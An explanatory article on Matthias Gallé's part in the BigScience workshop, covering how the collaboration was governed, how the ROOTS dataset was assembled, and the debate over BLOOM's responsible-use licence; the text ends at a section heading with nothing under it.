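# Matthias Gallé, BigScience and the governance of open language-model collaboration

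## What was BigScience, and what did Gallé do in it?

Matthias Gallé is a researcher in language technology who helped organize BigScience, an open research workshop that ran from the spring of 2021 to the summer of 2022. More than 1,200 people signed up. Hundreds of them built ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte collection of text in many languages, and BLOOM, a large language model with 176 billion parameters. Anyone may download BLOOM under a licence that forbids certain uses. Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, hosted the project, and French public institutions gave it computing time on the Jean Zay supercomputer. During the workshop Gallé worked at Naver Labs Europe, the research laboratory of the South Korean internet company Naver, and in 2022 moved to Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models.

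### Large language models in 2021

A language model estimates how probable a piece of text is. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, the project's main paper about its model, define the task over tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Here x₁ to x_T are the tokens of the text in order, and each factor is the estimated probability of one token given all the tokens before it. A program can use these estimates to write text by repeatedly picking a probable next token and adding it to the end. CNRS (2022), the French national research organization, compared the task to that of a predictive keyboard when it announced BLOOM. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, until its predictions fit a very large body of text.

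By 2020 researchers had found that language models could do useful work on tasks they hadn't been specifically trained for, given only an instruction or a few examples, and that performance tended to rise with size. The largest models were therefore the most interesting to study, but hardly any university could afford to train them, and most of their makers did not release them. Companies had, however, published the weights of some models, such as BERT, which fills in missing words instead of continuing a text, and a volunteer collective, EleutherAI, was training open models of its own. Le Scao and colleagues call EleutherAI the only non-corporate group outside China that was developing large language models before BigScience.

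The best-known closed model was OpenAI's GPT-3. Many academic groups had restricted access to it or none, and access alone would not have satisfied BigScience's founders. In the project's *Introduction*, a web page that set out its reasons, they objected that researchers could not see the training data or the checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Outsiders need the data to trace a bias in a model's output to its source in the training text, and they need the checkpoints to see when in training an ability appears. The founders also complained that several companies were spending energy on very similar private training runs, and that the models mostly served English.

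### From a grant application to BLOOM

The project grew out of talks among Thomas Wolf, co-founder and chief science officer of Hugging Face; Stéphane Requena of GENCI, the agency that procures France's national supercomputers; and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS, the computing centre that runs the Jean Zay supercomputer. The talks took place in late 2020 and early 2021, according to *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), a retrospective that Gallé co-wrote. The three discussed what a machine with close to 2,700 GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training, could offer AI research. They soon settled on a very large language model, with on the order of 100 billion parameters.

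Scientists from Hugging Face and French laboratories and companies joined them, and in February 2021 they applied for five million hours of computing, according to BigScience's *Short history*. The application listed openness, inclusion and responsibility as the project's values. The founders then invited researchers from other countries. Once the project had more than 200 participants, its organizers made it a one-year research workshop with live events and shared tasks, because they thought this format was among the most inclusive and flexible available.

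BigScience opened with an online event on April 28, 2021, held in two identical two-hour sessions for different time zones, according to its *Kick-off event* page. Most accounts put the start in May. Public events followed every two or three months, usually alongside an academic conference. The last was on May 27, 2022, in Dublin and online, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society in the field. BigScience released BLOOM in early July, after the organized part of the work had ended.

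The planned size of the model rose from around 100 billion parameters in the first talks to as many as 210 billion in the project's 2021 publicity. The final model, BLOOM, has 176 billion parameters and covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. GENCI's *Bloom* (2022) reports that the final training run took three and a half months and 1,082,990 hours of computation, a little over a fifth of the hours the founders had applied for. The run used 433 megawatt-hours of electricity, and GENCI estimates its carbon footprint at 25 tonnes of CO2.

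BLOOM's performance was only respectable. Le Scao and colleagues report that its accuracy on a broad set of English tests was roughly level with that of the original GPT-3, by then two years old, and below that of newer English-only models. When given no examples, BLOOM scored close to chance on multilingual tests of logical inference between sentences and of working out what a pronoun refers to. Further training on many tasks at once produced a variant called BLOOMZ, which scored considerably higher on those tests. BLOOM appealed to researchers because they could examine the model itself, along with a detailed record of how its makers had built it.

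### Gallé's roles, and what others led

BigScience divided its work among self-organized working groups, each with one or more chairs. It began with 10 groups and ended with 30. Gallé chaired the Workshop Organization group with Angela Fan, a researcher at Meta, and Suzana Ilić, a program manager at Hugging Face. BigScience's *Working Groups*, the shared document through which people joined, lists the group's tasks as defining how the collaboration could be structured, organizing the live events, and providing the newsletters, the forum and other means of communication. An early status note in the same document describes the group as planning a website and the opening event, inviting members, and talking to public and private providers of computing power. The group had 16 members at that point, including Wolf. It also had a vote when a working group's chair had to be chosen.

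This was an organisational role, and other teams chose the data, architecture and licence. Gallé still helped shape the whole project, because the group worked on the workshop's general set-up before most of the technical work began. The surviving documents do not show how much of the resulting design came from Gallé and how much from Fan, Ilić, Wolf or the other members.

Gallé's role in the closing event is better documented. *Challenges & Perspectives in Creating Large Language Models* (2022), the proceedings of that day, lists Gallé, Fan, Ilić and Wolf as both the organization committee and the program chairs. The same four edited the volume, which the ACL catalogues as *Proceedings of BigScience Episode #5* (2022). It contains twelve papers, several from outside the project, including EleutherAI's account of GPT-NeoX-20B, which its makers believed was the largest model of its type with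 public weights at the time. For the earlier public events, there is no comparable list of names, only the Organization group's general responsibility.

The BLOOM paper groups its several hundred authors by kind of contribution and lists Gallé among 35 "Major Contributors". Le Scao and colleagues reserve that heading for people "without whom BLOOM would not have happened", "and/or" people who gave more than 20% of their time to BigScience. The paper does not specify which criterion each person met, so Gallé may have been indispensable, may have worked steadily for about a day a week, or both. His tenth place in the list is random, because the authors shuffled all the names after the first.

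Gallé appears under two further headings. "Organization" covers people who coordinated BigScience or wrote the 2022 retrospective, and Gallé did both. "Tokenization" covers people who built BLOOM's tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, or wrote a 2021 paper on the subject, so the credit does not establish whether Gallé worked on the tokenizer itself. Benoît Sagot and Samson Tan chaired the tokenization group. In a single-author paper from 2019, Gallé had studied byte-pair encoding, a standard way of cutting words into pieces, and found that with a fixed vocabulary size, translation improved as the number of tokens needed to cover a text fell.

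Gallé also belonged to the Privacy group, which studied the protection of personal information and was responsible for removing it from the training data. His membership is weak evidence of how much he contributed, because participants joined a group by typing their names into the shared document. About fifty people did so for Privacy, and five others chaired it. The BLOOM paper lists the people who studied privacy under "Broader Impacts" and does not include Gallé there.

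The leading roles in governance belonged to other people:

- Wolf was "General Chair" of the whole workshop, and BigScience's *Organization* page credits Wolf, Requena and Lavallée as the early driving force behind it.
- Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face oversaw all the work on data and chaired the data governance group with Margaret Mitchell, a researcher in AI ethics.
- Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, Giada Pistilli, Somaieh Nikpoor and David Lansky chaired the legal and ethical group, whose work led to the model's licence.
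- Wolf, Valentin Danchev, Danish Contractor and Aaron Gokaslan chaired the group on sharing the model and the dataset.

Gallé was not on the member lists of the data governance group or the legal and ethical group.

### The VentureBeat article

In 2021 Gallé and six other participants (Jernite, Sanh, Tan, Wolf, Ilić and Mitchell) made the case for BigScience in an article for VentureBeat, a technology news site. They wrote that "technology giants" held most of the resources for building the best models, and that this raised the question of who decides which research gets shared. Using GPT-3 as their example, they argued that academics cannot answer important questions about such models' capabilities, failures and fairness as long as the models stay private.

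They modeled their alternative on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that houses the Large Hadron Collider. Open scientific collaborations there build very large instruments for a whole research community, and BigScience would do the same with a dataset and a model. They also hoped to create a "blueprint" for large-scale AI research initiatives. They thought AI was at a decisive moment, when it could either be developed as private in-house models or take an open and collaborative course. They likened this to the rivalry between proprietary and open-source software in the early 2000s.

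The comparison with CERN is loose. CERN is a permanent organization that its member states fund, while BigScience had a fixed term and borrowed time on a machine that France had already built. Both involve making a large research object together and sharing it, but the comparison doesn't settle who would pay for the next one.

The article is imperfect evidence of Gallé's own opinions. Gallé was one of seven people who signed it, and its opening, its complaint about the large companies and its passage on CERN follow the project's introduction page closely, in places word for word. Gallé presumably agreed with the argument, but the project had made it first.

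Only the biographical note at the end is about Gallé alone. It describes Gallé's focus in BigScience as how to inspect, control and update large pre-trained models, and it does not mention the organizing role. This technical focus fits the papers listed under *Matthias Gallé* in the ACL's online catalogue. In a 2021 paper, Gallé and three co-authors used control codes to steer a system that summarizes customer reviews. These codes are short signals that push the output towards relevant content and away from invented content. In another paper from the same year, Gallé and colleagues added small trainable layers to an existing translation model so that it could take on new languages one after another. Both methods change what a large model does without rebuilding it from scratch, which matters most to people who have access to the model.

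Gallé moved from Naver Labs Europe to Cohere as BigScience was winding down. The May 2022 proceedings list Gallé at Naver Labs Europe, and the December 2022 retrospective lists Gallé at Cohere. *Matthias Gallé*, an entry on The Org, a website of company organization charts, dates the move to September. Gallé also co-wrote a 2025 paper on Command A Translate, a translation model that Cohere built.

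## How was the collaboration run, and what did its organizers think worked?

BigScience never became a legal entity. It had computing time but no money to pay contributors, so its organizers had to rely on written rules, persuasion and the staff Hugging Face was willing to lend.

### Committees and working groups

BigScience's *Organization* page describes a steering committee in two parts. One part, the Scientific Steering Committee, consisted of every participant, about 260 people when the organizers wrote the page. Its members could propose directions and comment on any scientific or organizational matter, but their advice was not binding. People who joined the project became "advisors" by default, which only meant reading a newsletter every two weeks and sending feedback.

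The Public Infrastructure Steering Committee represented the people with a stake in the Jean Zay supercomputer, and it held the project's only formal veto. By a two-thirds majority, it could block decisions about how the project used the machine and what data passed through it. Its task was to ensure that the public machine was used for its intended purposes and that the project benefited the communities the machine served. The veto didn't cover other matters, such as who led a working group. Akiki and colleagues mention neither the committee nor any veto in their retrospective, so it is unclear whether this power ever mattered in practice.

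The working groups, which together formed the Organization Committee, did the work. Gallé co-chaired one of them, the Workshop Organization group. The first 10 groups matched the expertise of the early participants, and the number grew to 30 because anyone in the project could propose another by filling in a template in a shared document. Some of the later groups, such as those on biomedical text, historical documents and mathematical proof, had little to do with BLOOM, and a few continued as projects of their own. The organizers encouraged people to join several groups so that information would pass between the groups.

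On its page for newcomers, BigScience limited participation to researchers and people with professional expertise in the social side of the work. It warned that there was no mentoring programme and directed people who wanted to learn about AI to public events.

### Choosing a chair

Each group had at least one chair and could have three or four. Chairs coordinated the work, circulated summaries and kept the introductory material for new members up to date. If nobody else in a group was active, its chairs had to do a bare-bones version of its work themselves. BigScience's *Working Groups* document gave the example of the dataset groups, whose chairs would gather Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A model trained on that alone would have missed much of the purpose of the project, but the engineers would have had data to train on when their computing time became available.

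Chairs also enforced BigScience's *Code of Conduct*. Complaints went to the chairs' mailing list, and there was no separate address for complaints about a chair. The penalties, in order of severity, were a private written warning, a period without contact, a temporary ban and permanent exclusion.

The rules for choosing chairs show how the project mixed open participation with central control. Suppose that a group has two chairs and a third researcher wants to join them:

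1. The researcher adds a name to the list of chairs in the shared document, as a suggestion that the organizers will see.
2. The two sitting chairs have a say in whether to accept the newcomer.
3. If they object and the researcher persists, the Workshop Organization group votes.
4. If the researcher wins the vote but then does little, the organizers, "Thomas Wolf in particular", may ask the new chair to step down. They may also turn a candidate away at the start.

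Everyone was supposed to assume goodwill and listen to all the arguments, but the project's success took priority over anyone's wish to be a chair. The document includes an advance apology for "a certain degree of arbitrariness". It sets no quorum or majority for the vote and does not specify whether Wolf needed the group's agreement before asking a chair to leave.

The voters were insiders. Seven of the Organization group's 16 listed members also chaired other groups. Three evaluation chairs would have had a vote in a dispute over the evaluation work, though Akiki and colleagues do not mention any such dispute. When two candidates wanted to chair a group, the easiest solution was usually to appoint both, since a group could have three or four chairs.

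The Organization group also tried to widen the pool of leaders by approaching individual participants and asking what would make it easier for them to serve as chairs. The retrospective credits this to the group as a whole, not to Gallé.

### Consensus in writing

Akiki and colleagues describe the decision rule as consensus, meaning that a decision could go ahead once the group had addressed every concern raised by people who were directly affected or had relevant expertise. This is much less demanding than unanimity among 1,200 people, but unlike under majority rule, a single specialist with an unanswered objection could in principle hold up a decision that hundreds of uninvolved members liked. The rule only works if the affected people know that a decision is coming, so the chairs were responsible for alerting other groups.

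The organizers prioritized written communication so that people could contribute at different times and from different time zones. Most discussion took place on Hugging Face's own Slack, a workplace chat service, where participants joined as guests. Anyone could read the working documents in a shared folder, and each group's members could edit its files. Programmers settled many technical questions on GitHub, a site for proposing and reviewing code changes. All the chairs held a call every two weeks, and the whole project met at six live events. Live meetings turned out to be important for discussing anything nuanced, but they were hard to schedule with participants on every continent.

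### The ethical charter

The participants also wanted shared values to guide their decisions. In an account of the project on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website, they called these "instrumental" to making decisions in a group with very different backgrounds, and they planned to write a charter together.

Writing BigScience's *Ethical Charter* by consensus was slow. The drafters alternated between live meetings every two weeks, where people could debate what each value meant, and periods of written comment. Few people took part until there was a first draft to react to. Specialists in applied ethics and law then made a final revision, and the project adopted the latest version through a questionnaire. Akiki and colleagues acknowledge that the questionnaire left less room to discuss individual points, but it reached people who had no time for ethical debate. They don't report how many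 people answered or how many agreed. A questionnaire counts support, whereas the project's own idea of consensus required someone to address each objection. The charter partly makes up for this by giving any member who disagrees with one of its values a right to object.

The charter separates intrinsic values, which matter for their own sake, from extrinsic values, which are means to them. Inclusivity is an intrinsic value, while interdisciplinary work is extrinsic because it helps make the project inclusive, and the members could replace it if they found a better means. The drafters didn't rank the intrinsic values. They appealed to value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values, and to the Confucian idea of harmony, in which different parties coexist and the right balance depends on the context.

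This approach suited an international group, but it gives little help when values conflict, as when openness favours releasing a model to everyone but responsibility may favour restrictions. The charter promises an open release "taking into account the risks" and leaves the details to other documents, mainly the model's licence. It holds members accountable individually and collectively but, unlike the code of conduct, has no penalties.

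The charter probably did not shape every process in the training of BLOOM, although Akiki and colleagues write that it did. It gives the community's size as more than 900 researchers, over three times the number on the *Organization* page, so this version must date from well after the groups had started, too late to guide the earliest choices. The values in the grant application could have guided those.

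### Was it consensus or direction by a core?

BigScience's founding members set the main goal before most participants arrived. Within that goal, participants had a good deal of freedom to start groups, pursue research that BLOOM would never use, and argue over technical choices in documents that the whole project could read.

The power to overrule people was much more concentrated. The Organization group, Wolf and the supercomputer's committee held it, while the body that included everyone could only advise. Direct access to the supercomputer, Jean Zay, was even more limited. Because of French restrictions, joining the engineering group did not by itself give someone permission to use it.

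Deadlines also favoured the core. Akiki and colleagues call the project "very bottom-up and consensus based" from the beginning, but say this made it hard to take decisions and reach milestones on time. Hugging Face often solved the problem by assigning its own resources, so consensus depended on someone being able to step in when it took too long. Akiki and colleagues don't describe particular cases, so it is unclear whether the company's staff mostly carried out what the groups had agreed or sometimes decided for them.

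Linåker, Osborne and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 other open language-model projects for *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025). They found that governance was typically formal, with varying degrees of professional management. In their review of earlier work, they class BigScience as a grassroots project and also write that Hugging Face coordinated it. They note that most developers of open models work largely alone until release, and by that standard BigScience was unusually participatory, even with a strong core group.

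### What the organizers reported afterwards

The retrospective by Christopher Akiki, Giada Pistilli, Margot Mieskes, Gallé, Wolf, Ilić and Jernite is the fullest account of what the organizers thought had worked. It also comes closest to an assessment by Gallé from that time, but the seven wrote it in a shared voice, so its judgments are Gallé's only as a co-author. All seven were judging their own project, and three listed Hugging Face as their affiliation.

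The organizers judge BigScience favourably overall. They argue that it proved a very large open collaboration could build something ambitious in machine learning, and they credit this partly to a deliberate effort to include people from many countries and fields. They recommend approaching people outside the founders' networks early, while the goals are still open. Most of the people they contacted agreed to a call when the organizers explained where their expertise would fit. Besides ROOTS and BLOOM, they count at least 16 papers and several follow-up projects among BigScience's results.

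More than 1,200 people registered, but the authors could trace direct contributions to the released work for only 365 of them, or about 30%. They identified the countries of 308 of these contributors, who were spread across 38 countries, with the largest group in the United States. Linåker and colleagues report over 1,000 contributors from 66 nations, a figure that probably reflects sign-ups. The count of 365 can miss people who mainly organized calls or gave advice, since their work might leave no trace in a dataset or a model.

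Only 24 people answered the closing survey, about 2% of those who had registered. They rated communication within their groups very highly and communication between groups much lower. People who had joined late found the many channels and groups hard to navigate, and some respondents disliked the dominance of English. Most respondents, when asked what they would change, wanted "a bit more steering", an earlier chance to join and more funding. Almost 70% said they would take part in a follow-up project, and nobody ruled it out.

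That 70% is about 16 people. Even if the 24 respondents had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from just under half to about four-fifths. They weren't a random sample, because they chose to answer a survey at the end of the project, and people who had lost interest months before were much less likely to do so. The survey is therefore almost no evidence of how most participants felt, but it is better evidence that certain problems existed. The complaint about communication between groups deserves some weight, because the organizers had asked the chairs to prevent this problem and had set up regular calls for that purpose.

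### Three trade-offs

BigScience's organizers repeatedly discussed whether to create a legal entity that could raise money and hire staff. They decided against it, mainly because it would have taken too long. Staying informal also made it easier for company employees to take part, since they could join as individuals without asking their managers to approve membership of a consortium. But some companies' lawyers were wary of a project with no legal form. BigScience also could not pay contributors or cover costs such as licence fees, and the work depended on volunteers who had other deadlines.

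BigCode, a follow-up project to BigScience, built language models for programming. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) describes a research agreement between Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow. The two companies jointly led the steering committee, which broke ties when the community could not agree. They supplied the computing power and the equivalent of about six full-time employees, and Hugging Face spent $39,000 on paid data annotation. By the project's own estimate, volunteers put in at least as much time as the staff. BigCode had money and a clear way to end disputes without setting up a new organization, but the two companies had the final say. Its task was narrower than BigScience's and its model much smaller, so its success doesn't prove that BigScience chose the wrong structure.

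Akiki and colleagues think that a much smaller team, made up of the engineering group and some of the modeling groups, could have trained a multilingual model on a filtered version of OSCAR, an existing collection of web text. They rejected that approach because it would have ignored the goals of inclusion and responsibility, and because working on technical and social questions together let scholars from different fields meet.

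The collaboration's tasks depended on one another. Ideally, the participants would have settled the rules for data first, then chosen sources, then prepared and analysed the text, and finally used the analysis to improve the rules. But the date of the computing time was fixed, so they had to do much of this in parallel, "with more or less success". The authors hope that later projects will map such dependencies further in advance.

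Participants could have a real influence only if the organizers were willing to change the project in response to them, but each change made it harder to know what would be ready and when. Two Hugging Face employees, one full-time and one part-time, worked as technical program managers to keep the plan coherent. The authors "strongly recommend" that future projects put significant resources into these roles early.

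This is the paper's most practical advice, and it fits the rest of the evidence. The groups needed people whose job was to track what each group was waiting for, and volunteers with other commitments could not easily do that.

### Dependence on Hugging Face

Besides the program managers, Hugging Face provided the general chair, the chat system and staff who stepped in when deadlines approached. Akiki and colleagues consider it "far from certain" that BigScience would have got as far if the company had not set aside staff and other resources for it. They do not estimate how much it would have achieved, and there was no comparable project without a host to measure it against. The statement reflects well on Hugging Face, the employer of three of them, but it is more credible because it also weakens the case they most wanted to make, that volunteers can organize such work themselves.

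Nvidia plans to buy Hugging Face, which hosted BigScience. Tech.eu's *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9BN, says report* (2026) reported the deal on August 27, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, confirmed it a week later. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the platform would stay open to all model builders and would not require Nvidia's hardware. The sale has not closed. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, relayed news that the US Justice Department was examining the deal's effect on competition. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the target had not changed. If the sale goes through, a new BigScience hosted by Hugging Face would depend on Nvidia's willingness to lend it staff, which Huang's promises about the platform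 do not cover.

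## How were the data and the model governed, and how much of that was Gallé's?

BigScience's data governance group and its legal and ethical group set the rules for data and for the use of BLOOM, and neither listed Gallé as a member. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) set out the plan for handling text, and Gallé is not among its 21 authors.

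Gallé is also missing from the credits for ROOTS. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) lists who did what, down to people who added a single source. It credits Suzana Ilić, Gallé's fellow organizer, with coordinating the working groups. It also names more than a dozen people who worked on removing personal information, but not Gallé, who belonged to the Privacy group.

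Gallé did not co-write the papers on licensing either. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) made the case for behavioural-use licences before BigScience began, and *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) studied their adoption.

Gallé does not appear to have published a personal view on licensing. The nearest thing is the retrospective, which Gallé wrote with Akiki and five others. They present the licence and the data governance work as results of the project. They also criticize companies for "convenience experimentation", a philosopher's term for choosing data because they are easy to get, whether or not they suit the question, and add that web text under-represents people with little access to the internet. Gallé also seems to be a licensor, along with hundreds of other people, because the licence is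 an agreement between the user and "the participants of BigScience".

### The plan for data

Jernite and colleagues wanted people to keep some control over their text after someone had collected it for training. Their group's three leaders drafted a list of values, about ten members debated it, and the group later grew to more than 50. The final list of eight includes privacy, consent, the right to contest the use of one's data, and a fair share of the benefits. Participants with ties to Africa and South-East Asia had warned that fully open data can be exploitative, because outsiders may profit from a community's language and give nothing back.

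The plan has six kinds of participant, and one organization may fill several of the roles:

| Role | Who might fill it | Rights and duties |
|---|---|---|
| Rights-holder | An author, a newspaper, a person whose details appear in a text | Decides whether to share data and can ask for their removal |
| Provider | A publisher, an archive, a research group | Brings data in and sets conditions on their use, as far as its own rights allow |
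| Host | An institution close to the provider, often a non-profit | Stores the data, controls access and carries out removals; may decline data |
| Modeler | A team that trains a model | States what data it needs, obeys the conditions and passes on no copies |
| Helper | Lawyers and advocacy groups | Advise on the law and represent people whom the technology affects |
| Data Stewardship Organization | A forum with representatives of all the others | Supplies tools and standard contracts, but signs none of the contracts itself |

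The host must include the provider's restrictions, such as research-only use, in its contract with the modeler, and may add conditions of its own.

The data stay with the host so that deletion requests can be effective. If a thousand researchers have already downloaded a dataset, deleting someone's home address from the host's copy achieves little, and Jernite and colleagues note that unredacted copies of open datasets can circulate for years. Under their plan, modelers may not redistribute the data and may have to fetch a fresh version after a fixed time. Jernite and colleagues also wanted hosts in many countries, so that the person requesting a deletion and the host would usually be under the same law. The plan makes experiments harder to repeat, because two teams that train on the same dataset a year apart may get different text.

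The group also drafted a model contract between providers and hosts. It describes the provider's permission as perpetual and irrevocable, yet lets either side leave with 60 days' notice and a stated reason. After termination, both sides must stop using the data within 14 days and then delete them, but termination "does not affect" work already derived from the data, which would include a trained model. The group knew that people can sometimes extract personal details from a model and wanted to reduce that risk before training. The contract gives a provider no way to withdraw its text from a finished model, though the provider can require in advance that any resulting model carry a RAIL licence.

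### From a website to ROOTS

The actual route into ROOTS was more ordinary. Take a Spanish-language news site that a participant thought would make the collection less centred on a few countries:

1. The participant added the site to a list. Participants proposed 456 sites in this way, and with the home pages of sources already in BigScience's catalogue the list came to 614 distinct domains.
2. The data team looked for the site in 18 snapshots that Common Crawl had made in 2020 and 2021. It found nothing for 48 domains and no usable pages for another 27.
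3. Programs extracted the text and removed menus, advertisements and duplicate pages. Participants could inspect the effect of each step in a viewing tool and adjust it.
4. The team filtered out poor pages, then dropped every domain with less than two megabytes of text left. Only 147 datasets from this route remained.

None of these steps involved a contract with the site's owner. Under the plan, the owner or another provider would have agreed terms with a host before any training. But Laurençon and colleagues credit one participant with contacting licence holders, so some sources got more attention than this. The team also gathered the sources in one place, on Hugging Face's dataset platform, rather than with hosts around the world.

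Participants selected and documented the sources that make up 62% of ROOTS. The other 38% is web text from OSCAR. The team added it partly because BLOOM had to be comparable with earlier models, which had relied on such text, and partly because the team was about a third short of the data needed to make the best use of its computing time. Laurençon and colleagues call the use of web text a "point of tension" with their values of consent and privacy, since it is almost impossible to identify everyone who wrote a crawled page and ask permission.

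The deadline hurt the privacy work most clearly. One team had built a tool that used language models and back-and-forth translation to find personal information in more than 100 languages. The project did not use it on ROOTS because there was too much text, nobody could fully assess how the changes would affect the model, and the date for the computing time was fixed. Instead, the team searched the OSCAR text for fixed patterns such as email addresses, telephone numbers and social media handles. Such patterns miss a sentence that gives someone's name and illness. Laurençon and colleagues acknowledge that the removal was "far from exhaustive".

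Inclusion was also limited by how little text there was in some languages. English supplied 30% of the text, while the paper's group of African languages made up only 0.4 gigabytes of the 1.6 terabytes. Native speakers had helped choose and filter sources, which was not true of most comparable datasets, but they could not make up for the lack of digital text.

The release of ROOTS followed the plan more closely. BigScience opened a large part of the dataset only to people who committed to its ethical charter, and planned to treat each source according to its own licence. The data governance group had worked alongside the people building the dataset, but it presented its framework at a conference in June 2022, when BLOOM was already in training. Most of the framework was still untried, so ROOTS is a weak test of it.

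### What BLOOM's licence permits and forbids

BigScience (2022) dated its licence May 19, several weeks before it released the model. The licence allows anyone to copy, modify, share and sell access to BLOOM without paying, and it doesn't restrict the model to research or non-commercial work. It covers only the model; the source code is under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and the training data have their own terms.

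The complete text, which AboutCode's *BigScience RAIL License v1.0* reproduces in a public database of licences, ends with 13 forbidden uses. They cover:

- breaking any applicable law, and exploiting or harming minors;
- spreading verifiable falsehoods or personal information to harm people, defaming or harassing them, and impersonating them;
- publishing text without making clear that a machine generated it;
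- fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights, discrimination on the basis of protected characteristics or of behaviour and personality, and exploiting a group's vulnerabilities to manipulate its members;
- giving medical advice or interpreting medical results, and generating information for use in justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum.

Anyone who passes on BLOOM or a derivative of it must include these restrictions as an enforceable term in the new agreement and provide a copy of the licence. Derivatives include fine-tuned versions and even a separate model trained on BLOOM's output to behave like BLOOM. As long as the restrictions remain in place, developers may set their own terms. They can keep an improved version secret or charge for it, which some open-source licences would not allow.

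BigScience claimed no rights in the text that users generate, but its licence forbids them to use that text for certain purposes. Naver Labs Europe, Gallé's employer during the workshop, keeps a copy of the licence on its download server. The file name suggests that the copy accompanies material generated with BLOOM.

Suppose that a firm trains BLOOM further on laboratory reports and sells it to clinics to explain blood tests to patients. The licence forbids this, even if the model is very accurate or a doctor checks each answer, because the adapted model is a derivative and interpreting medical results is on the list of restricted uses. The firm also cannot leave the decision to the clinics, because it has to bind them to the same restriction. SK Telecom's *BigScience RAIL Guide* likewise tells the South Korean company's own developers to apply the restrictions to derivative models and to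 consult its open-source office before building a service. The firm could probably still test how well BLOOM reads old, anonymous reports, as long as nobody receives advice, although the licence does not define where evaluation ends and interpretation begins.

The firm could also ask for permission. In the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, Muñoz Ferrandis and Danish Contractor invite people with a harmless but forbidden use to ask the licensor for an exception. They were writing about a general version of the licence, which they adapted from BLOOM's with few changes. The advice is hard to follow for BLOOM itself, because it is unclear who could grant an exception on behalf of all the participants in an informal project.

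### The objections

Many people in the open-source movement object that a licence that forbids certain uses isn't open. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, has long required that a licence not restrict fields of use. AboutCode accordingly files BLOOM's licence under "Proprietary Free". Even BigCode, BigScience's successor project, concedes in *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1* that its similar licence "is not an open source license".

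Muñoz Ferrandis and Contractor reply that by "open" they mean free access and the freedom to redistribute and adapt. They introduced the name "OpenRAIL" because people kept asking whether BLOOM was open, and because Meta had released models whose use restrictions also limited them to research. This answers the charge of mislabelling fairly well, but it does not settle the disagreement of principle, since their critics think the most important freedom is to use a program for any purpose.

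Others complain that the terms are too vague or too broad. The licence's drafters asked for criticism, and Jernite, posting as yjernite in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, called the licence a starting point for further conversation. The first response came from someone who works on linguistic steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking text. A rule that every text must announce its machine origin "in any context" would defeat the purpose of that research. The drafters' general answer is again that users should ask for an exception, so that the licence can adapt to new uses. This is reasonable for a company with a legal department, but it gives researchers less certainty than a narrower clause would.

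Enforcement is the hardest problem. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell, in *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), imagines that BigScience releases a model, another company improves it, and a third person misuses the improved version. Normally only the owner of the intellectual property can sue for infringement, and depending on the details, that could be the original contributors or the company that improved the model. Mitchell compares this with a lawsuit in which the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit, is trying to enforce an open-source licence as a buyer of televisions that contain the software. It is unclear whether a victim of misuse could rely on a RAIL in a similar way.

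Muñoz Ferrandis and Contractor leave enforcement to each licensor's discretion. They argue that the restrictions deter misuse even if nobody is enforcing them, because someone always could, but they admit that this may not be enough. The licence also reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, which is hardly practical once someone has downloaded the weights. Their argument is weaker than the original one in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, which recommended such licences as a complement to legislation because they would be legally enforceable. A clause may well stop a cautious firm like the one with the blood tests, but an anonymous harasser has little reason to fear enforcement by hundreds of unincorporated licensors.

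### Where the licences stand now

BLOOM's licence had far more influence through image generators than through language models. Stability AI adapted it for Stable Diffusion, its popular image generator, as Muñoz Ferrandis recounted on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website. McDuff and colleagues found that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted responsible AI licences by the end of 2023. They called for standard clauses because a growing variety of wordings would confuse users, but thought that some fields, such as medicine, might need their own restrictions.

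The number of models on Hugging Face with a licence from the OpenRAIL family has kept growing, but their share has fallen. In June 2025 there were about 77,000, of which 28,613 used Stable Diffusion's version and 1,785 used BLOOM's. That was about 27 for every 100 models under Apache 2.0, down from about 63 in the earlier count. These figures probably overstate the licences' appeal, since anyone who adapts Stable Diffusion or BLOOM has to keep the restrictions and may simply keep the licence too.

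The Open Source Initiative's *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?* describes a proposed panel on that question and on whether the existing definition of open source was adequate for AI systems. The definition of open-source AI that the organization adopted in October 2024 still requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and BLOOM's weights do not meet that requirement.

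They fail it for a narrower reason than many other models do. In *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a discussion juliaferraioli started on the initiative's forum, one participant contrasted BigScience with companies that release only weights. Someone with enough computing power could use BigScience's code and data documentation to train a similar model, so the RAIL mainly limits the freedom to use the model and has less effect on the freedoms to study and modify it.

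Cohere, where Gallé went after BigScience, released the weights of Command R+ (2024) and Command A (2025) under a Creative Commons licence that excludes commercial use, and added an acceptable-use policy. A firm would need a separate agreement with Cohere to sell any product built on either model, whereas BLOOM's licence allows any commercial use not on its forbidden list. Cohere chose these terms as a company, so they are not evidence of which approach Gallé prefers.

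## Does Gallé's later view of model training leave room for open collaborations?

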